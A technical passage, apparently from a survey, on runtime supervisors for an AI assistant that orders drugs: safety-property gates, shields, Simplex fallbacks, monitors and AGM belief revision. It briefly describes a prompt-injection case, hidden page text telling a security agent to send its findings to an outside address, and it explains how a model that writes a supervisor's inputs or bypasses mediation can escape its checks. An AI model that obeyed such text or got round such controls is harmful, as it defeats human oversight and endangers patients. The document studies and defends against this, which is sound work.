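One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the deciding program on the history plus the proposed action, and blocks the action if this extended history contains a bad prefix. No bad prefix takes effect, so the enforcement is sound. The enforcement is also transparent, because an acceptable stream has no bad prefixes and the gate therefore never interferes with it.

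The other direction shows that nothing beyond safety properties is possible. Suppose a gate is sound and transparent for a policy that isn't a safety property. Then some unacceptable trace x has no bad prefix. Feed x to the gate one action at a time:

1. The first action of x also begins some acceptable trace. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action there, and the gate has the same information in both cases, so it allows the action in x.
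2. Suppose the gate has allowed the first t − 1 actions. The first t actions of x also begin some acceptable trace. By the same reasoning, the gate allows action t.
3. By induction the gate allows every action, so the whole of x takes effect. But x is unacceptable, which contradicts soundness.

Ray's definition of soundness requires only that no bad prefix take effect. A liveness property has no bad prefixes, so a gate that allowed everything would satisfy it, and the last step of the proof would fail. The proof holds under the definition given above, which matches the one Ligatti and colleagues use.

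The theorem still holds if the gate chooses at random or substitutes actions. A good substitute can make an override less disruptive, but the gate can enforce only the same policies as it could by blocking alone.

#### A daily dose cap

The policy is that no patient receives more than 4 grams of paracetamol between one midnight and the next. Every violation occurs at a definite moment, when an order takes the total past 4 grams, so this is a safety property. A program can check compliance by keeping one running total for each patient and date.

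If today's total is 3.5 grams and the model proposes 1 gram, the gate blocks the order because it would bring the total to 4.5 grams. The blocked order adds nothing to the total, so an hour later the gate can still allow 0.5 grams. The total resets to zero at midnight.

The date has to come from a clock the hospital trusts. If the model could write the date on its own orders, it could start a new total whenever the old one reached the limit. Ray requires the same for the cap on daily transfers in the payments example.

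#### A check after every sedative

Another policy requires that every sedative eventually be followed by a check. A trace with one sedative order followed by endless temperature readings violates this policy, but each of its prefixes could still continue with a check.

When the model proposes the sedative, the gate has to decide immediately. If it blocks the order, it also blocks the acceptable stream "sedative, check", so the gate isn't transparent. If it allows the order and the check never comes, the patient has already received the sedative and the gate can't take it back. Ray's example of a payment that needs a later confirmation has the same form.

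The hospital can change the policy instead. "No second sedative until a nurse has checked the patient after the first" is a safety property that a gate can enforce, though it doesn't ensure that the check happens. "A nurse examines the patient before any sedative" is also a safety property, but it protects against a different danger. The hospital could also require a check within 30 minutes and let the supervisor order one as the deadline approaches. That makes the check much harder to forget, but the nurse could still arrive late, because the supervisor can't control the nurse's movements or stop time from passing.

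Fisman and Sudit's software advises instead of enforcing. Their *runtime consultant* recommends next actions after which the best outcome is still possible. If people do something else, it works out new recommendations from there, as a car's navigation does after a missed turn. They suggest using it, for example, to adjust a drug dose as vital signs change. Because a consultant doesn't have to guarantee anything, it can work towards a liveness property, and it could keep recommending the check until somebody did it.

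### Rules that can never fire

A supervisor can also contain a rule that no sequence of orders can break, perhaps because somebody mistyped a condition. Such a rule looks like protection but does nothing, so a hospital would want software that finds these rules before the supervisor goes live.

Ray proves that no program can do this for every policy. The proof uses machines with two counters that they can raise, lower and test for zero. These simple machines can carry out any computation, and no program can decide for all of them whether they will ever halt. Ray turns each machine into a policy that has a bad prefix only if the machine halts. A program that could recognise every dead rule could therefore also decide which machines halt, which is impossible. A gate can still enforce such a policy one action at a time, because it only has to keep the counters up to date and doesn't have to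 predict whether the machine will halt.

The difficulty goes away for a useful class of simpler policies, in which totals only go up, rules compare totals only with fixed numbers, and each patient's totals are independent of everyone else's. Ray shows that a program can find the dead rules in these policies using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the policy (the complexity class PSPACE), though it may take exponential time.

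The proof reduces an infinite search to a finite one in two ways. First, all amounts above the cap have the same consequences, so a total in whole milligrams with a 4,000 mg cap needs only 4,002 values, one for each amount from 0 to 4,000 and one for "over". Second, patients' totals don't interact, so the program can study one patient instead of every possible ward, because if any patient could break the rule, that one could.

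The daily cap and "no orders after discharge" belong to this class. A rolling cap, which limits the total over any 24-hour period, doesn't, because its running total falls as old doses drop out of the window. A gate can enforce a rolling cap by storing the time of each dose, but Ray's method can't analyse this cap in advance.

### Every order has to pass through the supervisor

These theorems assume that every action reaches the gate, a property engineers call *complete mediation*. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, which studies AI agents that test websites for security holes. Such an agent has to be able to attack its client's site but must not attack anyone else's.

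The agent works under a *contract* that lists its permitted targets, its allowed and forbidden actions, its budgets, and the places where it may send its findings. In one example, the agent may make up to 10,000 requests to the client's own web addresses, using only the two types of request that fetch information. A page on the site contains hidden text telling the agent to send everything it has found to an outside address. If the agent tries to comply, the gate blocks the request because the address isn't on the list, and it would do so whatever had prompted the attempt.

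For a contract C and a finite sequence of proposed actions P, let Run(P) be the actions that the gate lets through. The main theorem is that Run(P) satisfies C for every P. The proof is by induction on the length of P:

- If P is empty, nothing takes effect, and the contract holds.
- Suppose the contract holds so far, and the agent proposes one more action. If the gate blocks it, nothing changes. If the gate allows it, that is because the action satisfies the contract given everything that has already taken effect, so the contract still holds.

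David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The proof makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its actions, so the theorem covers a model that an attacker has taken over. The theorem covers only finite sequences and excludes liveness properties.

The proof is short because it assumes that every relevant action reaches the gate before it happens, with a correct description, and doesn't happen if the gate blocks it. Lean can't check these assumptions because they concern the installed system. For example, an operating system can determine where an encrypted web request is going but not whether it fetches or changes information. A gate that enforces the contract in the example must therefore be placed where it can read requests before they are encrypted.

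The *trusted base* consists of the parts whose failure would void the guarantee. Here, those parts are the gate's code, the points where the system intercepts actions, and the contract. The main attraction of the design is that the trusted base doesn't include the language model. Anyone who relies on the theorem also has to trust Lean's small core and the definitions the researchers gave it.

The hospital's supervisor monitors every order that the model sends to the pharmacy, but a drug can reach a patient in other ways. If the model can also change the settings on an infusion pump, the daily cap doesn't limit what flows through the pump. If a nurse takes paracetamol from the ward cupboard without recording it, the running total is too low and the next order may be an overdose. Schneider warns of the same problem in software, where a rule against sending messages works only if its definition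 of "send" covers every way of sending one, however obscure.

Schneider also requires *isolation*, meaning the supervised program must not be able to alter the supervisor's state. The hospital assistant breaks this condition because the model supplies some of the information the supervisor relies on. If the model wrongly extracts "takes no blood thinner" from a note, it in effect disables part of the interaction rule for that patient. The dose cap is less exposed to such errors if its totals come from the pharmacy's dispensing log. A hospital should therefore check which of each rule's inputs the model can write.

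Inspecting the model's tools in advance can't replace mediation. David and colleagues show that if tools can run arbitrary computations, no program can decide for every tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. Blocking an attempt at a gate doesn't require this prediction, because the gate can act when the attempt occurs, provided the tool can't bypass it.

### Acting before a violation is inevitable

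In Ray's theorem, nothing happens unless the gate lets an action through, so blocking is always safe. This does not hold for patients, because a drug they have already taken keeps working whatever the supervisor does next.

In an invented example, a model proposes a dose of a sedative with a delayed effect every hour. The patient's level of sedation is a whole number, and a level of 4 or more is dangerous. The level falls by 1 each hour unless it is already 0. Each dose adds 2 to the level two hours after the nurse gives it.

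One supervisor checks only the current level and blocks a dose when the level is 3 or more. Another also accounts for doses that have not yet taken effect.

| Hour | Checking only the present level | Also counting the dose still to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 0: allow | Level 0: allow |
| 1 | Level 0: allow | Level 0: allow |
| 2 | Level 2: allow | Level 2, with 2 to come: block |
| 3 | Level 3: block | Level 3, nothing to come: allow |
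| 4 | Level 4: dangerous | Level 2, with 2 to come: block |

The first supervisor blocks at hour 3, but the dose from hour 2 is already in the patient. The level falls from 3 to 2, and then the dose raises it to 4, which no decision at hour 3 could have prevented.

The second supervisor is a *shield*. Ray describes shields as gates placed over learned systems that control something, and counts the gate in the theorem as one. According to Fisman and Sudit, researchers developed shields for reactive systems, where a supervisor has to act without delaying or skipping a step. A shield needs a model of how the system changes, and it uses the model to find the states from which a violation is still avoidable. The standard calculation works backwards from the violations:

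1. Start with W, the set of all states that don't themselves violate the policy.
2. Remove from W every state in which each available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.
4. At run time, allow an action only if every state it could lead to is in W.

In the example, a state is the present level together with the amount due to act in the next hour. With levels from 0 to 3 and either 0 or 2 to come, W starts with eight states. From level 3 with 2 to come, the next level is 4 whatever the supervisor does, so step 2 removes that state. The second round removes nothing, because every remaining state has at least one action that stays inside W. Only a dose given at level 2 with 2 to come leads to the removed state, so the shield blocks only that dose.

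A cruder rule that blocked every dose at level 2 or above would also keep this patient safe, but it would block doses at levels 2 and 3 with nothing still to come, which the shield allows. If the model is right, the shield blocks a dose only when that is necessary to keep the patient safe.

*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of forward-looking enforcement to systems that keep changing between decisions. In its cruise control example, a car starts at 10 metres per second, 95 metres behind another car travelling at about 13.9 metres per second, and must stay more than 10 metres back. A faulty controller orders acceleration at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, a steady speed at 6 seconds, and acceleration again at 9 seconds. Without enforcement, the car eventually comes closer than 10 metres.

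Their enforcer predicts the car's motion and edits the commands:

- It delays the first acceleration until 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 metres.
- At 5.22 seconds the gap drops below 100 metres again, and the enforcer inserts an order to hold a steady speed.
- At 9 seconds, with a gap of 79 metres, it suppresses the order to accelerate.
- At 10.67 seconds it inserts an order to slow down.

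Based on the reported figures, the gap was closing at about 5.5 metres per second by then, so the car was still about 70 metres back when the enforcer slowed it. A supervisor that checked the 10-metre limit only once a second could have reacted far too late.

The run also shows how much the choice of model matters. The enforcer's model forbids the car to start accelerating when the gap is under 100 metres, but a driver who accelerated at 99 metres and then braked in time would never break the 10-metre rule. The enforcer follows its model correctly, but the model is much stricter than the policy, so the enforcer isn't transparent with respect to the policy. The researchers tested a single scenario of their own design, which illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often it helps.

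### Switching to a simpler controller

Computing W for a whole hospital ward would be infeasible, because each extra variable multiplies the number of states. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, does not require computing W. It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a switch between them.

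The engineers need only a set of states from which the fallback is proven to keep the system safe, not every state from which some action could avoid a violation. The switch leaves the capable controller in charge as long as the system is sure to be inside that set at the next decision. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it can hand back control once the system has a comfortable margin.

For the sedative, the fallback could be "give no more doses". It works from every state with a level of 3 or less, except level 3 with 2 to come. These are the same seven states as for the shield, because the shield can't do better than withholding doses either. In general, the fallback works from fewer states than a shield does, so Simplex intervenes earlier.

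The hard part is finding a safe fallback. Suddenly stopping some drugs is dangerous. A patient taken off a drug that supports blood pressure, for example, may collapse. For such drugs, the hospital would need a tested protocol for reducing the dose gradually, and the supervisor would have to switch to it while there was still time to carry it out. Ligatti and colleagues identify the limiting case, a policy that treats every trace as a violation, including the one in which nothing happens. No supervisor can enforce such a policy, because every fallback would violate it.

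### When the patient doesn't fit the model

A shield's guarantee applies to the model, and a patient may not behave like the model. Suppose a patient with liver disease doesn't clear the sedative, so the level never falls. The shield allows doses at hours 0 and 1 and blocks at hour 2, as before. At hour 3 the level is 4, even though the shield's calculations were correct for a patient who clears the drug normally.

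One remedy is to compute the shield for a range of patients. If each hour the level may either fall by 1 or stay where it is, the calculation also removes level 2 with 2 to come. The new shield allows a dose only at level 0 or 1, with nothing still to come. It protects the patient with liver disease, but it may leave the ordinary patient with too little sedation, because that patient soon settles into one dose every three hours instead of every two under the first shield.

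Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, do something similar with probabilities. Their monitor estimates the risk that a system will soon violate a policy, given noisy observations. One example is whether an aircraft should land while vehicles are moving near the runway. The monitor uses simulated runs to learn a range of probabilities, rather than a single number, for each possible change of state. It then reports the highest risk that any combination of values in those ranges would produce.

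They prove that this never gives a lower risk than an ideal monitor would if it had the same observations and knew the true probabilities. The proof requires the true probabilities to lie within the learned ranges. If the monitor has learned that between 1% and 5% of patients clear a drug slowly, but the figure on this ward is 10%, its risk estimates may be too low. Their method also takes the list of states and possible changes as given, so it has no range for a change that nobody thought of.

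Even a wider model always leaves something out. For example, if another drug doubles the sedative's effect, a single dose adds 4, and even the more cautious shield allows a dangerous dose at hour 0. So it makes sense to test the model against the patient while the system is running.

Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex* does this for controllers of physical systems. It starts from a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings, along with a proof that the model is safe. From these it derives conditions for a program to check at run time, and proves that the safety result carries over to the real system as long as the conditions hold. There are three kinds of check:

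- A *model monitor* tests whether the latest change in the system is one that the model allows.
- A *controller monitor* tests whether the controller's latest decision is one that the model allows.
- A *prediction monitor* tests, before a decision takes effect, whether the system would stay safe even if its surroundings departed from the model by up to a stated amount.

If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback, as in Simplex.

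For the sedative, a model monitor compares each hour's measured level with the model's prediction. If the patient with liver disease starts at level 1 with no earlier dose still to take effect, the model predicts level 0 an hour later. A reading of 1 reveals the problem while the patient is in no danger, and the supervisor can stop all further doses before any has acted. But if the same patient starts at level 0, there is no sedative to clear, and the predictions for hours 1 and 2 are correct. The first mismatch comes at hour 3, when the model predicts 3 and the nurse measures 4.

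In that case the model monitor detects the problem at the moment of harm. A prediction monitor could prevent the harm by refusing the dose at hour 1, if the stated amount of departure covers an hour in which the drug level doesn't fall. Somebody still has to choose that amount based on what they know about patients, and a larger amount means withholding more doses from people who clear the drug normally.

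## Choosing a rule for revising beliefs

Gates and shields act on what the supervisor believes about a patient, and those beliefs change throughout the day. In the earlier warfarin case, the pharmacist's entry "takes warfarin" conflicts with the extracted sentence "takes no blood thinner" only because the supervisor also believes that warfarin is a blood thinner. The three can't all be true, but logic alone can't determine which one is false. Dropping the belief that warfarin is a blood thinner would restore consistency just as well as dropping the extracted sentence.

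The standard theory for choosing a rule for revising beliefs is AGM, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their 1985 paper, *On the logic of theory change*, presents general postulates for changing a theory, which are conditions that any rational method has to meet, and a construction that satisfies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces AGM to two older lines of work, one on updating databases and one on how a rational person changes opinions.

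### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents beliefs as a *belief set* K, which contains every sentence that follows from it. Cn(X) is the set of all sentences that follow from X, so K = Cn(K). A real belief store holds a short list of sentences, and K is that list plus everything the list implies. The symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then".

There are three operations:

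- *Expansion*, K + p, adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows.
- *Revision*, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent.

Expansion has only one possible result, but the other two leave a choice. Eight postulates limit the choice for revision.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
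|---|---|---|
| Closure | K \* p = Cn(K \* p) | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | p ∈ K \* p | The result contains the new sentence |
| Inclusion | K \* p ⊆ K + p | Nothing enters except what follows from p and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K \* p | If p doesn't conflict with K, no old belief goes |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K \* p | The result contains no contradiction unless p itself is one |
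| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K \* p = K \* q | The wording of the input makes no difference |
| Superexpansion | K \* (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K \* p) + q | Learning p and q together adds nothing beyond learning p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K \* p, then (K \* p) + q ⊆ K \* (p ∧ q) | If q fits with the result of learning p, learning both together loses nothing either |

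Contraction has eight postulates of its own. Closure and Extensionality carry over, and two more govern the removal of conjunctions. The other four are:

- *Inclusion:* K ÷ p ⊆ K, so contraction adds nothing.
- *Vacuity:* if p ∉ K, then K ÷ p = K.
- *Success:* p ∉ K ÷ p, unless p is a logical truth.
- *Recovery:* K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, so putting p back restores everything.

Two identities connect the operations. The Levi identity builds revision out of contraction, and the Harper identity does the reverse:

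K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

K ÷ p = K ∩ (K \* ¬p)

A supervisor that follows the Levi identity accepts "takes warfarin" by first withdrawing "does not take warfarin" and then adding the new sentence. If it only needs to withdraw "does not take warfarin", it can follow the Harper identity and keep only the current beliefs that it would still hold after accepting "takes warfarin".

Recovery is the most disputed of these conditions. Suppose the store contains the belief that a patient had a severe reaction to penicillin, which implies that the patient had some reaction. The note turns out to be about somebody else, so the supervisor withdraws "some reaction" and must also withdraw "severe reaction". The next day the patient mentions a rash after penicillin. The supervisor adds this, which implies "some reaction", and Recovery then requires it to restore "severe reaction" too. The Stanford Encyclopedia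 of Philosophy gives a similar example, in which learning that George is a shoplifter revives an abandoned belief that he is a mass murderer.

Revision avoids this problem. Recovery works by keeping the conditional "if there was some reaction, it was severe". When contraction is only a step towards accepting "there was no reaction", that conditional has no effect, because its "if" part is now taken to be false.

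### One revision, worked through

Let *w* mean that the patient takes warfarin, *b* that the patient takes a blood thinner, and *a* that the patient is allergic to penicillin. The store contains ¬*b*, *w* → *b* and *a*. It follows that the patient doesn't take warfarin, so K also contains ¬*w*. The pharmacist then enters *w*.

A *possible world* specifies whether each statement is true or false. Only one world fits K, and it has no warfarin, no blood thinner and an allergy. Four worlds fit the pharmacist's entry, so the supervisor must select which of them to consider. Suppose its designers rank worlds by which beliefs the supervisor would have to give up, with lower numbers for more plausible worlds.

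| World with warfarin | What goes, besides "no warfarin" | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner, allergy | The extracted sentence | 1 |
| Blood thinner, no allergy | The extracted sentence and the allergy | 2 |
| No blood thinner, allergy | "Warfarin is a blood thinner" | 3 |
| No blood thinner, no allergy | "Warfarin is a blood thinner" and the allergy | 4 |

The supervisor selects the lowest-ranked world that fits the entry. The revised beliefs are that the patient takes warfarin, takes a blood thinner and is allergic to penicillin, as a pharmacist would conclude.

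Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that for languages with finitely many basic facts, every method that satisfies the eight postulates works like this. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, states their theorem as follows. Write [p] for the set of worlds where p is true. A revision method satisfies all eight postulates if and only if each K has a ranking of the worlds, with ties allowed and the worlds of K at the bottom, such that

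[K \* p] = the lowest-ranked worlds in [p].

The 1985 construction, *partial meet contraction*, reaches the same results in a different way. To remove ¬w, it starts with the *remainders*, which are the largest subsets of K that don't imply ¬w. Here there are four, one for each world in the table. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the contracted set contains the sentences common to all of them. Adding w then completes the revision. Partial meet contraction satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction, and every method that satisfies them has this form. It also satisfies the two postulates on conjunctions if the selection follows a transitive preference.

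Gärdenfors's notion of *entrenchment* ranks sentences instead of worlds. Less entrenched sentences go first, and if p implies q then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and keep p. When the supervisor removes p (and p isn't a logical truth), a belief q survives exactly when p ∨ q is more entrenched than p. The ranks in the table supply an entrenchment for each sentence, namely the lowest rank at which the sentence is false. For ¬w this is 1, so:

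- The allergy stays, because "no warfarin, or an allergy" is first false at rank 2.
- The pharmacology stays, because "no warfarin, or warfarin is a blood thinner" is first false at rank 3.
- "No blood thinner" goes, because "no warfarin, or no blood thinner" is already false at rank 1.

All three constructions give the same revised beliefs, so a designer can use whichever is easiest to specify. A pharmacist might find it easier to rank pharmacology above a sentence extracted from a note than to rank every possible patient.

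### What the postulates leave open

The ranking produced the good result, which the postulates alone did not guarantee. For this store and this entry, any non-empty selection of the four worlds satisfies all eight postulates, so 15 results are permitted. In 12 of them, the supervisor's revised beliefs no longer include the penicillin allergy, although the pharmacist reported nothing about penicillin. In 3 of those 12, the revised beliefs include the claim that the patient has no such allergy.

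Picking a well-known method is not enough either. Dalal's revision operator satisfies all eight postulates and ranks worlds by how many facts they change. If the supervisor starts from "no warfarin, no blood thinner, allergy" and learns that the patient takes warfarin, the nearest world changes only the warfarin fact. The supervisor would then believe that the patient takes warfarin but no blood thinner, and a rule against giving ibuprofen with a blood thinner would not apply. Because the operator only counts changed facts, it gives up the knowledge that warfarin is a blood thinner rather than the extracted sentence.

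The designer can prevent this by revising with "takes warfarin, and warfarin is a blood thinner" as a single input, which makes the correct world the nearest one. Makinson's *screened revision* protects such statements more directly, by making some beliefs immune to revision. Another proposal limits changes to the parts of K that share vocabulary with the input. That would keep the belief about the allergy, but it would also keep "no blood thinner" unless the input included the fact that warfarin is a blood thinner.

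Nada Amin's *reviser* (2026), a project listed on Reservoir, the package index for the proof checker Lean, demonstrates the gap. It defines two ways to revise a list of simple beliefs. The first removes the opposite of the new belief and then adds the new one. If the list contains the opposite, the second deletes the whole list and keeps only the new belief. Lean has checked proofs that both methods satisfy Success, Inclusion, Vacuity and Consistency. Yet revising {a, b} by ¬a gives {b, ¬a} under the first method and {¬a} under the second. If a is "takes no warfarin" and b is "allergic to penicillin", a supervisor using the second method would delete the allergy when the pharmacist entered warfarin.

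The project covers only simple beliefs, each a single fact or its negation. The list of beliefs implies nothing beyond its own entries, and "consistent" means only that no fact appears with its negation. "Takes warfarin" and "takes no blood thinner" could therefore both be on the list, because the list cannot express that warfarin is a blood thinner. Amin lists compound sentences as future work. The planned system would also have a language model propose revision methods with their proofs. This use of proof concerns changes to the supervisor's rules.

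The two methods would disagree even without these limits. With full belief sets, the counterpart of deleting the list is *full meet* revision, which keeps only Cn(p) whenever p conflicts with K. Aravanis notes that full meet revision, like Dalal's operator, satisfies all eight postulates, and that critics have called full meet revision amnesic.

A designer therefore has to supply a ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, point out that the theory offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. Some of the information needed is in the store's structure. Suppose one store lists "takes ibuprofen" and "takes omeprazole", while another lists "takes ibuprofen" and "takes omeprazole if and only if ibuprofen". They have the same consequences, so AGM assigns them the same K. But when the patient stops taking ibuprofen, the first store should keep the belief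 that the patient takes omeprazole, and the second should drop it. Theories of *belief bases*, which revise the list rather than its consequences, can express this difference, and dependency records can make it explicit.

### Revising more than once

The eight postulates relate different inputs to the same K, but they don't connect K's ranking with the ranking that the supervisor should use after a revision. On a ward, corrections arrive one after another. Darwiche and Pearl proposed four conditions for an input p followed by an input q:

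- *DP1:* if q implies p, then (K \* p) \* q = K \* q. A more specific report makes the earlier one redundant.
- *DP2:* if q implies ¬p, then (K \* p) \* q = K \* q. A report that contradicts the earlier one cancels it.
- *DP3:* if K \* q implies p, then (K \* p) \* q implies p. If q alone would lead the supervisor to believe p, hearing p first doesn't prevent this.
- *DP4:* if K \* q doesn't imply ¬p, then (K \* p) \* q doesn't either. Hearing p first never makes q count against p.

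In these conditions, K must stand for the supervisor's whole state, including its ranking, because two supervisors with the same beliefs can have different rankings and so respond differently to the next report.

Amin's list-deleting method fails DP2. Suppose a hospital ward's store says that a patient takes warfarin and is allergic to penicillin. If a clerk enters "no warfarin" by mistake, the method deletes everything else. When the clerk corrects the entry to "takes warfarin", the allergy is still missing. Aravanis proves that full meet revision also violates DP2, because after a conflict it treats all the worlds that the current beliefs rule out as equally plausible and so loses the earlier ranking.

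The four conditions allow more than one revision method, and the differences between these methods could harm a patient. *Natural revision* moves only the most plausible worlds that fit the new sentence to the front of the ranking. *Lexicographic revision* moves every world that fits the new sentence ahead of every world that doesn't. Both satisfy the eight AGM postulates and DP1 to DP4.

Suppose the store contains the belief that a patient takes neither warfarin nor aspirin. Its plausibility ranking puts this case first, taking only one of the drugs next, and taking both last. A pharmacist reports that the patient takes warfarin, and then a nurse reports that the patient takes aspirin.

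| | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking after "takes warfarin" | Warfarin only; neither; aspirin only; both | Warfarin only; both; neither; aspirin only |
| Beliefs after "takes aspirin" | Aspirin, no warfarin | Aspirin and warfarin |

Under natural revision, the nurse's report causes the supervisor to drop the warfarin from its beliefs, although nobody has withdrawn it. The interaction rule is therefore never applied to aspirin and warfarin, which together raise the risk of bleeding.

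Liberatore (2025), in *Iterated belief revision*, examines which rankings these methods can reach through a series of revisions. Lexicographic revision can reverse a whole ranking, which full meet revision can't do, but it can't make two unequally plausible worlds equally plausible, as full meet revision can. Some other methods, such as severe revision, can reach any ranking except complete indifference, but they do so by erasing distinctions between worlds that may be unrelated to the new sentence. A hospital that expects to learn that two diagnoses are equally likely shouldn't rely on lexicographic revision alone.

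### New information about an old fact, or a new fact

Revision is for cases where the old beliefs and the new sentence describe the same moment. When the world has changed, the operation is an *update*, which gives different results.

Suppose the record shows that a patient takes exactly one of two blood thinners, warfarin or apixaban, but not which. If the family says the patient takes warfarin, the supervisor should conclude that the patient doesn't take apixaban. But if a doctor has just started the patient on warfarin, that conclusion doesn't follow, because the patient may already have been taking apixaban and may now be on both. A supervisor that revised its beliefs when it should have updated them would rule out this most dangerous possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which has a similar example with a book and a magazine on a table, describes a remedy from Katsuno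 and Mendelzon, which is to attach a time to every sentence. "Exactly one blood thinner at 8:00" and "warfarin at 10:00" then don't conflict, and they don't exclude apixaban at 10:00.

### Whether to accept every input

The success postulate requires the revised set to contain the new sentence, whatever it says and wherever it comes from. When the store holds the model's claims and the input is the supervisor's own finding, that finding overrides any claim that conflicts with it. If the model has correctly extracted "no penicillin allergy" from a specialist's letter and the supervisor then imports an old, false allergy label from the hospital record, the revision adds the label and removes the true sentence.

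If the model's extractions are the inputs instead, they take priority, and a misread note can overwrite what a pharmacist confirmed an hour earlier. Either way, when two entries conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one regardless of which has better evidence. Success still suits a supervisor that receives only verified entries, because it ensures that a correction takes effect.

*Credibility-limited revision* gives up Success. The designer specifies a set C of credible sentences, and the supervisor revises only by those:

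K ∘ p = K \* p if p ∈ C, and K ∘ p = K otherwise.

A credibility-limited rule either accepts the new sentence or leaves the old beliefs unchanged, a condition that *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) lists as relative success. If the model misreads a potassium level of 4.5 as 45, which no patient could survive, the supervisor can reject the reading and leave its stored beliefs unchanged. The same paper proves that no credibility-limited operator exists once the framework allows inconsistent belief states, so the supervisor must first repair any contradiction in its stored beliefs by other means.

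Accepting or rejecting the whole sentence is often too crude. Three refinements would be useful on a ward:

- *Selective revision* accepts part of an input. From "takes warfarin and has no allergies", the supervisor might accept only the warfarin. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends this idea to changes in the world.
- The operators in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) recognise a middle grade of credibility. The supervisor doesn't accept a sentence of that grade, but it stops believing the opposite.
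- Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, describe operators that reject a sentence at first but accept it together with an explanation.

The middle grade seems right for a note that casts doubt on an allergy label. But once the supervisor believes neither "allergic" nor "not allergic", a rule that blocks penicillin only for patients it believes are allergic will let the order through. The rule must also block or refer unknown cases. Otherwise, weak evidence will have the same effect as a negative allergy test.

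In Booth and Varzinczak's example, the claim that a five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles becomes believable once we learn that the king visited a local school. Similarly, a very high daily dose of morphine looks like an error until the medical record also shows years of opioid treatment. Booth and Varzinczak's method gives each world a lower and an upper rank. A world that fits the input qualifies if its lower rank is no greater than the smallest upper rank among all worlds that fit.

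Suppose the world "high dose, no earlier treatment" has lower rank 3 and upper rank 0, and the world "high dose, long treatment" has 2 for both. For the input "high dose", the smallest upper rank is 0. Both worlds have lower ranks above 0, so neither qualifies and the supervisor rejects the input. For the input "high dose after long treatment", only the second world fits, and it qualifies because its lower rank is no greater than its upper rank.

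Many credibility-limited methods can't treat "high dose after long treatment" as credible without also treating "high dose" as credible, because they require anything more general than a credible sentence to be credible too.

All these methods leave the designer with the hard decision of choosing C or the ranks. If the designer counts only sentences that agree with the hospital record as credible, a false allergy label in the record will stay forever. If every extraction is credible, the supervisor must accept all of them, as Success requires. To choose C sensibly, someone has to measure how often each source is wrong about each kind of fact. Weighted repair, which keeps the beliefs with the greatest total weight, needs similar measurements.

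### Logics without a satisfactory contraction

AGM assumes a logic that contains all of classical propositional logic. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues observe in *A Generalisation of AGM Contraction and Revision to Fragments of First-Order Logic* that this excludes Horn logic and most description logics. Rules in Horn logic have the form "if A and B, then C". People use description logics to write many formal vocabularies, including medical ones.

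Recovery can fail, whatever method the supervisor uses to withdraw beliefs, if the language lacks the conditional that Recovery relies on. Suppose a language has only two sentences, "some reaction" and "severe reaction", and the second implies the first. If the supervisor believes both and must withdraw "some reaction", it has to withdraw "severe reaction" too. Adding "some reaction" back doesn't then restore "severe reaction", as Recovery requires.

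In *On Generalizing the AGM Postulates*, Flouris, Plexousakis and Antoniou determined exactly which logics support operators compatible with their generalised version of the theory. For the six basic contraction postulates, the condition covers every belief set K and every part B of it that is weaker than K but contains more than logical truths. There must be another set C, also weaker than K, such that B and C together imply all of K. The tiny language fails this condition because, when K contains both sentences and B contains "some reaction", no set weaker than K supplies the missing "severe reaction".

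*Updating Description Logics using the AGM Theory*, by the same researchers, applied the test to families of description logics and gave a contraction operator for those that passed. For logics that fail the test, *Extending AGM Contraction to Arbitrary Logics*, by Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, constructed a contraction that requires no connective other than "and". It satisfies every AGM postulate except Recovery, which is a small loss given the problems with that postulate.

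Belief bases have the same problem even in classical logic, as Flouris and colleagues reported in 2004. If the list contains only "severe reaction", contraction by "some reaction" leaves it empty, because contraction can only keep sentences already on the list, and the list had no conditional.

### How much computation revision takes

A program can always carry out contraction if the logic is *finitary*, which means it has only finitely many sentences with different meanings. The logic of a hospital store built from a fixed list of yes-or-no facts is finitary, but the temporal logic used for policies such as "every sedative is eventually followed by a check" isn't, because it can describe infinitely many different sequences of events.

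Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, prove that non-finitary logics have infinitely many contraction functions that satisfy the postulates but that no program can compute. Restricting the belief sets to a simpler class doesn't remove these functions if the class is still non-finitary. The result is plausible because, with infinitely many sentences to contract by and more than one acceptable choice for each, there are more ways to choose than there are programs. For linear temporal logic, however, Klumpp and Ribeiro construct an infinite class of computable contraction functions by representing both beliefs and preferences as automata, machines with finitely many states that read infinite sequences.

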